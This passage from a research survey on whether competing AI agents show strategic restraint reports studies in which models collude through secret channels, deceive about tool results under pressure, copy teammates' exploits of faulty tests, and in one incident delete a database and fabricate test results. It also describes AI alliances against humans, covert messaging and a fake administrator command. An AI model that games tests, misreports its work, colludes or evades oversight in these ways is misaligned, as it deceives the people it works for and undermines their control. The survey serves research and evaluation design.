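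Published summaries of the jurors' reasons suggest that they hold ruthless play against finalists. Jurors rejected Llama 3.3 70B as "self-serving and cutthroat" and had concerns about Amazon Nova Pro's manipulative tactics. Some finalists tried to exploit this. Qwen's QwQ-32B told the jury that its opponent's "ruthless tactics directly led to eliminations like yours".

If jurors punish betrayal, players have a reason to keep their promises even to those they expect to outlast. Murphy makes the same point about *Agent Island*, where aggressive play may help a player survive but can cost it votes in the final. Keeping a promise to avoid losing votes would be strategic restraint.

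But some models tried to eliminate rivals the jury might favor. DeepSeek R1 told an ally, "P2's jury appeal outweighs ours—eliminate them now." Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed targeting another player because the eliminated players might prefer that player in the final. Both models could still win, so this was leader-targeting, even though the kingmakers' expected votes prompted it.

This evidence is weak because lechmazur chose the quotations for entertainment, and jurors may have given moral reasons for votes they cast on other grounds. Jurors also had to reject one of two finalists, so a complaint about the loser doesn't show that the winner had behaved any better. A stronger test would compare jurors' votes on finalists who had betrayed them with their votes on finalists who hadn't.

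### Secret partnerships between competitors

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied players who could agree to help each other while both were still competing. They offered twelve language models a private communication channel or a set of secret strategic hints, and described both tools as unfair to the other players. A model could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who also had to agree.

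Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but this depended on the wording. When a neutral description didn't mention the unfairness, Qwen accepted the private channel 58% of the time and Claude accepted it every time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted the tools no more than 16% of the time, except for one that sometimes exceeded that rate when the offer also warned of penalties.

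GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hints, but it nearly always invited Claude to share them, and Claude refused. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active partnership.

To see what partners did with the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. The private channel changed the partners' play considerably:

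| Measure | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges when possible | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Bluffs | 43.9% | 51.4% |
| Points per game | 10.3 | 31.8 |

Partners revealed their cards in about 80% of their messages and agreed not to challenge each other in about 74%. In the other game, *Cleanup*, players gather apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. There, too, the partners kept scoring while the other players' scores largely stopped rising.

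These results show collusion, because the partners agreed to cooperate while both could still win, and both expected to gain at the other players' expense. Kingmaking would begin if one partner could no longer win but kept protecting the other. The reported averages can't show whether that happened.

Some of the missing challenges may be strategic restraint, in which a player gives up a possible gain by letting a partner's bluff pass because it expects the same favour in return. The agreements weren't binding, so the partners faced an alliance dilemma, in which each might gain by challenging the other anyway. Players given the secret hints, though, may simply have been obeying the instruction in them not to challenge their partners. Players who used the private channel worked out their own agreements. If they were holding back for strategic reasons, they should start challenging again once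 a partner breaks the deal.

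## What could carry over to deployed AI agents

Companies deploy AI agents to sell goods, write software and check other agents' work. A behaviour that researchers first saw in games, such as sparing a rival or hiding strength, would carry over if these agents also showed it in real tasks.

Restraint seen in games could carry over to deployed agents in two ways. Training might have made an agent passive, for example habitually reluctant to attack, or the agent might work out for itself when strategic restraint is to its advantage. The setting matters in both cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its role, incentives and peers as well as on the underlying model, so the same model may act differently in a game and at work.

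### Five premises

An agent at work has the same reasons to hold back as a player in a free-for-all game if five things are true:

1. Rivalry: three or more agents compete for something that only one of them can have.
2. Visibility: they can see who is ahead.
3. Harm: they can hurt particular rivals or shut them out.
4. Time: they deal with each other long enough for waiting to pay.
5. Self-interest: training or instructions make each agent pursue its own result, or its owner's.

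The four dynamics depend on different premises. Leader-targeting requires all of them except time, since a single vote can be enough to remove a leader. Threat concealment requires only partial visibility, because rivals must see some signs of an agent's strength and the agent must be able to change those signs. Delayed aggression depends most on harm and time. Kingmaking requires rivalry and the power to decide who wins, but not self-interest, because a kingmaker's own result gives it no reason to prefer either candidate.

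Real settings also have two safeguards that most of the games lack. Courts or software can enforce contracts, so an agent that breaks a deal may not keep what it gained. An agent's principal, the person or company it works for, can also inspect it, change its instructions or switch it off. The agent may then behave well because of how its principal is likely to respond, regardless of what its rivals would do.

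### Three settings

Suppose several companies each use an agent to set prices and negotiate with buyers in an online marketplace. The conditions of self-interest and time both hold, because each company wants its agent to make money and the agents compete every day. Rivalry is weaker. Only one seller gets each sale, but the others can win the next customer, so an agent can make money without coming first.

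In a marketplace, the weakest premise is that an agent can harm a particular rival. A seller usually attacks rivals by cutting its price, which is expensive and hurts all of them, not just the leader. A seller that makes $3 on each item and cuts the price by $1 must sell 50% more to earn the same profit. A false complaint to the marketplace's operator would be cheaper and easier to aim at the leader.

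The most likely form of restraint among sellers is a price truce. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to match any cut, so buyers pay more. A cut would be profitable if nobody reacted, so the truce can meet all four conditions for strategic restraint, even though no seller is hiding strength or planning an attack.

Suppose a company uses agents from several vendors to build one product. The agents can read each other's code, reject it, overwrite it or use up a shared computing budget, so visibility and harm both hold. Rivalry and self-interest are doubtful, because the company wants the product finished and can instruct every agent to work toward that. Both would apply if the company ranks agents by how much of their work it accepts, or plans to keep only one vendor. Time is also uncertain. A project may last for months, but an agent that starts each task with no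 memory can't carry out a plan to wait unless it leaves itself notes.

In the third setting, agents judge other agents by grading their answers, picking the model that will handle a task, or hiring subcontractors. The candidates are rivals, and the judge's job is to compare and exclude them. The most important factor is whether the judge is also a candidate, because it can then gain by voting out its strongest rival. Otherwise, loyalty or habit may decide close cases, as when *Agent Island*'s jurors favoured finalists from their own provider. The time condition often isn't met in this setting, because many selections involve a single decision.

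| Dynamic | Sellers in a marketplace | Agents sharing one company's work | Agents that judge or select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-targeting | Unlikely through prices, easier through complaints | Possible if the company ranks agents | Possible if judges also compete |
| Threat concealment | Possible, since costs and stock are private, but rivals have little means of uniting | Unlikely, since an agent that looks weak gets less work | Possible before a vote by rivals; otherwise candidates gain by looking strong |
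| Delayed aggression | Possible once a rival depends on a deal, unless a contract protects it | Unlikely if agents lose their memory or the company checks their work | Unlikely in one decision, possible over several rounds |
| Kingmaking | Rare, since a losing seller seldom chooses the winner | Possible if an agent due for replacement reviews its successors | Plausible wherever a judge has no stake |

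The table contains judgements about incentives, not observed rates. Experiments have tested parts of the argument, usually one or two premises at a time.

### Agents that compete while judging each other

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how rivalry changes a discussion. Four models from different companies proposed answers to the same question over several rounds, reading each other's earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the models were told in the prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In a third version, an outside model acting as a fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

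Another model scored the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Higher scores in the table mean more of this behaviour.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival contest | Contest with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
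| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition made the agents more hostile and boastful, especially when questions had no single right answer. The fair judge reduced this, but accuracy on the search questions fell by half.

The prompt may explain much of the effect. A contest in which losers disappear is a familiar story, and a model may boast and attack because characters in such stories do. Ma and colleagues introduced the single winner and the threat of removal together, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the role. The models' own explanations don't help either. When the researchers told o3 that it had lost, it blamed the rules for its excessive competitiveness in 86% of cases, compared with 7% when they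 told it that it had won.

In another version, the agents voted on whose proposal was worst. As players dropped out, the voters' explanations contained more attacks and more scapegoating, meaning criticism of an opponent to protect oneself. Despite this hostility, the results broadly matched the models' order on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which suggests that the votes mostly fell on weaker proposals. If the agents had been targeting the leader, they should have removed the strongest models early. They may simply have followed the instruction to pick the worst proposal.

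### Incentives in professional tasks

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, isolated the effect of incentives more carefully. They wrote 1,532 professional tasks in two versions with the same facts, tools and requirements. One version was neutral. The other added one of four inducements:

- pressure, such as a threat to replace the agent
- an incentive, such as a ranking or reward
- an opportunity, such as weak checking
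- a conflict between two demands

In a typical task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the agent can either admit this or claim to have downloaded it. A language model judged whether each agent had misrepresented the facts, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table gives averages across nine models.

| Task | Deception in the neutral version | Deception with an inducement |
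|---|---|---|
| Reporting the results of tools | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects | 31.3% | 87.0% |

When agents reported tool results, incentives led to more deception than any other inducement in eight of the nine models. The prospect of gain can therefore change how an agent behaves in ordinary work, which supports the self-interest premise. This finding doesn't show how agents treat rivals, because the deception concerned the agents' own work.

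Some of this deception may also come from obedience. In one example conflict, an agent assessing a claim learns that its department wants to keep the original conclusion without a new review. If the agent hides contrary evidence, it may be doing what it thinks the department wants, with no gain for itself.

Heavy-handed prompts can make a model deceive less. With a single incentive, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tool-reporting tasks and refused in 24.2%. With all four inducements, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%, often with a safety warning. So a staged scenario can exaggerate a behaviour by inviting the model to play a part, or hide it by making the manipulation obvious.

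### Unequal power over a shared resource

Agents working for one company may share a computing budget, and one of them may have more control over it than the rest. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested a simple version of this. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each agent takes between $0 and $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good. An agent's payoff for the round is

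amount taken / 3 + amount remaining / 4

In the equal version, everyone chooses at once. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, the agent who chooses last also has no $30 limit and can empty the pool. In a fourth version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

For the six models with the fullest results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of games between equals, 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a king who could lie. Each model played five games of each version, so the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Most kings took too much too early, which is a failure of restraint.

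GPT-4o was an exception. As king it kept the pool alive in every game, taking about $15 a round until round 12, when it took about $75. The arithmetic of the last round explains the change. If $84 is left when the king chooses and it takes x, its payoff is

x/3 + (84 − x)/4 = 21 + x/12

Taking $75 instead of $15 therefore earns the king $5 more and costs each of the other three agents $15.

The king's stated reason for waiting was that the pool would regrow, and in round 12 it wrote that there was no further need to consider regrowth. On a chart, this looks like delayed aggression, but the king would have had the same reason to wait if the other agents had never reacted to anything. Waiting for a resource to grow, like waiting for reinforcements in Risk, isn't strategic restraint. Someone who saw a deployed agent spare a shared budget until the end of a project could easily mistake that kind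 of patience for strategic restraint.

Borah also replaced the royal labels with "Agent A" and "Agent D" to check whether the models were playing the part of a king. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five games, and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five. The labels therefore don't explain the behaviour of those two models, though both were still told they were in a game with a payoff formula.

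In some cases, limiting an agent's power helped more than choosing a different model. With GPT-5 in charge, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average under a king and all 12 under a boss, who differed from a king only in having a $30 limit. A company can weaken the harm premise by restricting what an agent can take, without changing the agent's goals.

### What reinforcement learning does to cooperation

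Many models start out fairly cooperative, so the self-interest premise depends partly on how developers train them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own score. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Neither knows at first who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before claiming them. Their combined score is highest if the coins always go to the player who values them more.

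In every game, ordinary training ended in greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other the truth about their private information but then claimed all the coins. Two greedy agents earned 27.5 points each per round, compared with 49.9 for agents rewarded for the pair's total. An agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, learned to insist that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled it to more coins, and the larger model went along with it.

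Role-playing is a poor explanation for this drift, because the models changed during training while the games stayed the same. Agents that start out cooperative can therefore become self-interested simply because each developer rewards its own agent's success.

Piche and colleagues then tried a remedy called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more common. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner, so that the weight on an action at time t becomes

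A(t) + β · B(t) · S(t)

Here A(t) is the action's advantage for the agent and B(t) is its advantage for the partner. S(t) adds up the agent's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Training favours actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well (S(t) is positive) and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly (S(t) is negative), so the agent learns roughly to treat its partner as it has been treated.

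In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, two agents trained this way earned 109.8 points each, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents. Against a greedy opponent, they lost narrowly, 82.0 to 86.5. They took advantage of a partner that always cooperated, winning 134.0 to 102.7, as the fourth condition for strategic restraint predicts when a partner never retaliates. But in the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated even with a partner that always cooperated, so their restraint there may have been partly habit.

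The remedy isn't fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. All the games had two players, so no player had to consider whether a third would gain from a fight.

Another remedy, which needs no extra term, is to train agents against a varied mix of opponents. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), a paper from Google, agents trained this way learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They have to work out during each game what kind of opponent they face and adapt to it, so another agent can learn to extort a larger share from them. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation.

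VentureBeat presents this method as a way to stop companies' agents from undermining one another, such as two pricing algorithms in a race to the bottom. Whether ending that race is an improvement depends on who owns the algorithms. If one company owns both, it stops wasting money, but if they belong to competing sellers, what the researchers call cooperation would be a price truce, and buyers would pay more. Training agents to show restraint toward one another could therefore harm other people.

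### How habits survive training

Training can also spread a habit that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simplified form, for training that makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

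Suppose an agent waits before attacking in half of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.4. The covariance between waiting and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so waiting becomes 10 percentage points more common after one round of training. This can happen even if waiting didn't cause the higher reward. Perhaps careful planning did, and attempts with careful planning also tended to include waiting.

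The paper demonstrates the effect in a small artificial example, where the reward depends only on a hidden measure of each action's quality and the trait is only correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when they were correlated with high quality and rarer when they were correlated with low quality, although the reward function stayed the same. A habit of patience could spread this way during training on games and then persist in jobs where it serves no purpose.

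More varied training may instead favour agents that think about what will earn reward. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare these reward-seeking agents with agents that earn reward without thinking about it. In the model, reward-seeking is more likely to take over when training is more diverse, even if it is very rare at the start. A reward-seeking agent would hold back where it expected restraint to earn reward, without needing a fixed habit of patience, so the five premises would be a good guide to its behaviour.

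Neither model measures restraint, and it is still difficult to predict how a trained goal will generalise. Because researchers lacked a principled way to do so, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share work can also pick up behaviour from one another after training has ended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by exploiting it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, much as agents from several vendors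 might on a joint project.

When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Much of the copying persisted when the record showed that the cheat had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

The effect carried over to new tasks, but only to a limited extent. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing yet in the record. Of those that had come across an accepted cheat in the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule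 on the second. A company that regularly starts new agents may therefore limit the spread of bad habits, just as it limits agents' ability to carry out long plans.

The wording of the instructions mattered as well. A single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of code as permission to cheat, and that a teammate's cheat also shows them a method that works. Both explanations involve imitation more than rivalry, since the agents weren't competing for anything. If restraint spread the same way, it would look coordinated, but most agents would be copying a habit without working out how others would respond.

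Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed an accepted cheat.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real deployments have produced more incidents than measurements. Piche and colleagues describe how crawlers collecting training data for language models competed to download code from small hosting sites, and overloaded some of them until they went down. The crawlers were competing for a limited resource and able to do harm, and they showed no restraint. But the account contains no sign that any crawler knew about the others or intended the damage. The incident is a real case of the overuse in Borah's game, although it had no equivalent of the game's king.

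In the other incident, which Xu and colleagues mention, a user of the coding platform Replit reported that its agent had deleted a production database without permission and had invented data and test results to hide its failures. This resembles the deception in their tool-reporting tasks. The incident involved one agent with no rival, so it is weak evidence about free-for-all contests.

Neither case shows an agent sparing a rival, hiding its strength from competitors or timing an attack. VentureBeat's pricing algorithms are an illustration, not a record of what sellers' agents did. Logs from marketplaces where agents set prices would settle the matter, because they would show whether a seller passes up a profitable price cut only when its rivals can respond.

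### Whether rival AIs would restrain each other

The question matters most for future systems that are more capable than people. If such systems were rivals, they might keep each other in check, or they might unite against humanity.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several powerful AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may gain influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could also become casualties of a long war between AIs.

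The argument relies on the AIs' values being at least partly independent. If each of ten independent AIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten came from similar training and shared its flaws, the chance would stay close to 10%. A friendly minority would also need enough power to affect the outcome.

Several AIs can coexist only if the first doesn't eliminate the rest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the next AI prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

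attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the leader strikes long before its rival is ready.

This leader has no reason to delay once its attack is ready, because waiting only gives the other AI time to defend itself. But in So Long Sucker or Risk, waiting can help because rivals weaken each other or a third player might punish an early attack. The simple model leaves out such a third player.

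*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that hostile AIs would ally despite having no loyalty to each other, because they could bargain with each other much faster and more precisely than with people. Each extra round of talks without people would give the AIs another chance to improve the deal for themselves. The essay compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The tribe makes one power a reasonable offer, but the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so they discover the scheme and agree on something better for both.

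The author also suggests ways AIs could trust each other. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choice, or they might hide messages in ordinary text. They might also jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. People couldn't join such an agreement because they couldn't verify what the successor valued.

Commenters on the essay objected that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some native peoples did much better than others depending on whom they sided with. The author replied by asking how often the colonised ended up better off. One commenter expected AIs that partly share human values to form a coalition around them, and the rest to form a rival bloc. Another pointed out that a well-designed service can erase an AI's memory after each request, so that it doesn't know who is asking or what happened before. That would remove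 the time premise, and with it most opportunities to bargain.

In game theory terms, AIs that might combine against people face an alliance dilemma. They could gain by working together, but each might do better by reporting the others for a reward. Learning agents escaped a similar dilemma when researchers gave them enforceable contracts, so much depends on whether AIs could make binding agreements with each other and whether people could make them a credible counteroffer. Current models provide some evidence of both collusion and reporting. Ten of the twelve models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested almost always accepted secret tools for colluding against other players, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even after a teammate had got away with exploiting it.

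Whether AIs decide independently matters as much here as it does for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument. If 20 AIs each had an independent 5% chance of reporting a conspiracy, it would stay secret 36% of the time, compared with 95% if they were copies that all made the same choice. Using models from several vendors therefore protects against conspiracies only to the extent that those models would decide differently.

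## Testing for restraint by changing the situation

An agent that has never attacked a rival may be showing strategic restraint, or it may just be passive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 play two-player simulations of nuclear crises. The model's median peak of escalation was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in scenarios with one, on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. Anyone who had watched only the games without a deadline would probably have called the model passive.

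Watching more of those games wouldn't have distinguished restraint from passivity. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely, and that either kind of agent would leave a rival alone on 99% of turns. After 1,000 peaceful turns, the observer still has no reason to favor one explanation, because both kinds of agent would be equally likely to produce that record. Now suppose the observer removes the threat of retaliation. If a restrained agent would then attack 45% of the time and a passive one still only 1%, a single attack makes restraint 45 times as likely as passivity.

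The remedy is to change one fact that affects how others will respond, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently. This directly tests the fourth condition for strategic restraint. Payne's comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which Payne acknowledges may explain part of the change in behavior.

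### Replaying a decision

Researchers can run such a test on a language model after the game is over. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that records all the input an agent had received before each step of a task. A researcher can edit one item, such as a tool's output or a line of the history, and rerun the agent from that point many times.

One rerun isn't enough because a language model's output is partly random. Models on shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. The edited reruns therefore need a comparison group of unedited reruns, not just the original game.

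Researchers also have to decide what the other players do after the edit. The cleanest option is to stop at the agent's next decision, before anyone can respond to it. They can also let the others respond freely, as *MACIE* (2025) does after overriding one agent's actions. This shows the effect on the whole game, but the result depends on the opponents' behaviour as well as the agent's.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a third method, changing one answer in a finished conversation and replaying the user's later messages exactly as recorded. This would work badly in a contest, because the rivals' recorded moves would be responses to a situation that no longer exists.

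### One test for each dynamic

| Dynamic | What to change | Prediction | Likeliest false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-targeting | Which of two equal neighbours has more victory points | Attacks shift to the new leader | The leader is simply a richer target |
| Threat concealment | Whether rivals can see the agent's army | The agent keeps its army small only when they can | Being visible makes the agent cautious in general |
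| Delayed aggression | The announced length of the game, or the chance of retaliation | Attacks move with the deadline, or come sooner when retaliation is unlikely | The agent reacts to a word such as "final" |
| Kingmaking | Which finalist has which identity | The vote follows the identity | The voter favours whoever comes first on the list |

In the leader-targeting test, one neighbour might have 8 victory points and the other 5, and the researcher swaps the two numbers. The points should come from something the agent can't capture, such as completed missions. Otherwise the agent may attack the leader just to take them. As a second check, the researcher can make finishing second worth as much as finishing first. An agent that attacks the leader to win should then stop targeting it.

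Varying the number of rivals helps show whether threat concealment comes from fear of a coalition or from general caution. Hiding strength is useful mainly against several rivals, so an agent that hides just as much from a single rival probably isn't worried about a coalition.

The researcher also has to change what rivals can see without changing how they communicate. *Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games* reports that some models played Liar's Bar differently when they received the full game history and could talk to each other. Communication caused most of the change. If a test reveals the agent's army by opening a message channel, the channel may change how the agent plays.

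For kingmaking, suppose finalists X and Y have each made a speech. A researcher can test whether a juror is loyal to X by swapping the speeches, so that X now has Y's. But if X stays first on the list, a juror that always picks the first name will vote for X both times and look loyal. The test therefore needs four versions, covering both ways of pairing names with speeches and both orders of names. A loyal juror picks X in all four, while one that judges the speeches always picks the finalist with the same speech. To test for revenge, the researcher can swap which finalist betrayed the juror earlier in the game.

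### Changing when the game ends

Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a test much like the one for delayed aggression. Two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Games last at most ten periods. In one condition, the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown, while in the other they know that it is exactly ten.

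Across four models, this change raised the share of games with an attack from 65% to 100%. Claude Sonnet went from attacking in none of 20 games to attacking in all 20, so its earlier restraint didn't come from inability or a fixed habit.

However, Chupilkin's result isn't evidence of delayed aggression. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 had an attack in the first period and only one had its first attack in the last. In their private notes, the agents often reasoned backwards from the final period, when no one can retaliate, and concluded that they should attack at once.

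A model may also react to the description of the game without reasoning about its end. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play a public-goods game. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as strategic players might. But they didn't contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. The models seem to have responded to the type of game, not to how many rounds remained. To check for this, a researcher can announce 10 rounds in one condition and 20 in another, keep the rest of the wording the same, and see whether the timing of attacks changes.

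The comparison condition needs care too:

- Leaving out the length altogether can make play erratic. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents without this information seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the effect depended heavily on the model.
- Games with fixed and random endings should have the same average length, as in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025). A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round lasts 10 rounds on average, so it is a fair match for a fixed 10.
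- The change has to reach the players. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that judged models by the best strategy for a game with a known end, although the prompts had never told them when it would end.

Another safeguard is to test a change that shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This doesn't change the best strategy, but how much the models cooperated depended on the size of the payoffs. If an irrelevant change affects an agent's attack rate as much as the threat of retaliation does, the test isn't evidence of strategic restraint.

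### Critical State Analysis

Full games of Diplomacy are expensive to repeat, and their results vary so much that small effects are hard to see. Duffy and colleagues therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which replays a single important phase between 30 and 120 times. This uses about 1/80 as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the same number of full games. An experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10.

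They used the method to study persuasion. They set up a position in 1920 in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one phase of negotiation. (A prompt in the paper's appendix gives this role to France.) Mistral-Small played all the other countries. The researchers changed only the method of persuasion, and ran 20 trials of each:

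- reason
- a sincere apology
- a lie
- an appeal to empathy
- an appeal to fairness
- a fake administrator's command that the recipient supposedly had to obey

An attempt succeeded if another country stopped labelling the persuader an enemy. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and both lies and apologies did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The fake command worked in 31% of attempts, about as often as the best ordinary method, but it shifted the recipients' attitudes more than twice as far. Of the several models that played the persuader, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake command.

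The position and the recipients stayed the same, so the instructions are the most likely cause of these differences. But the trials used only one position and one model as the recipient. They also ended before anyone moved, so they show only what the recipients said about the persuader.

To test restraint in the same way, a researcher could choose a phase in which the agent can capture an ally's undefended supply centre, and replay it repeatedly. Half the replays would add a notice that the ally's player has quit and its units will stay put for the rest of the game. If the agent attacks more often in those replays, fear of the ally's response was probably holding it back in the others.

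The saved history can distort such a replay. Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from earlier rounds influenced models, and found that new orders succeeded more often when the earlier ones were left out of the prompt. After ten peaceful turns, a model may stay peaceful because it is copying itself. Replaying the phase with a shorter history would reveal this. Tests of delayed aggression need several phases or whole games, because a single phase can't show how long an agent would wait before attacking.

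### How many replays a test needs

Suppose an agent attacks in 33% of replays when its target can retaliate, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 45% when it can't. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of replays needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

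where p₁ and p₂ are the two attack rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and power. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.2475) / 0.0144 ≈ 255

The test therefore takes about 510 replays in total and costs less than $43 at the price Duffy and colleagues give. Detecting a rise half as large, from 33% to 39%, would take about 1,000 replays per condition. With 20 replays per condition, as in the persuasion experiment, a test could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 75%.

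These figures assume the replays are independent. Turns within one game are not independent, because an attack on turn 5 may provoke revenge on turn 6, and a promise of peace may affect every later turn. Treating such turns as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives an example from pilot data, where three language models reviewed the same code changes. An effect appeared significant (p = 0.044) when the analysis treated every review as independent. Grouping the reviews by code change raised the p-value to 0.19, and grouping them by project raised it to 0.25.

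The number of turns needed grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of turns per game and ρ measures how alike turns in the same game are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 turns per game and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The researcher then needs about 1,710 turns per condition, or 86 games, instead of the 13 games that would supply 255 turns.

As a simpler and safe default, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each independent run to one number. For a game, this could be the share of turns on which the agent attacked. The researcher then compares games rather than individual turns.

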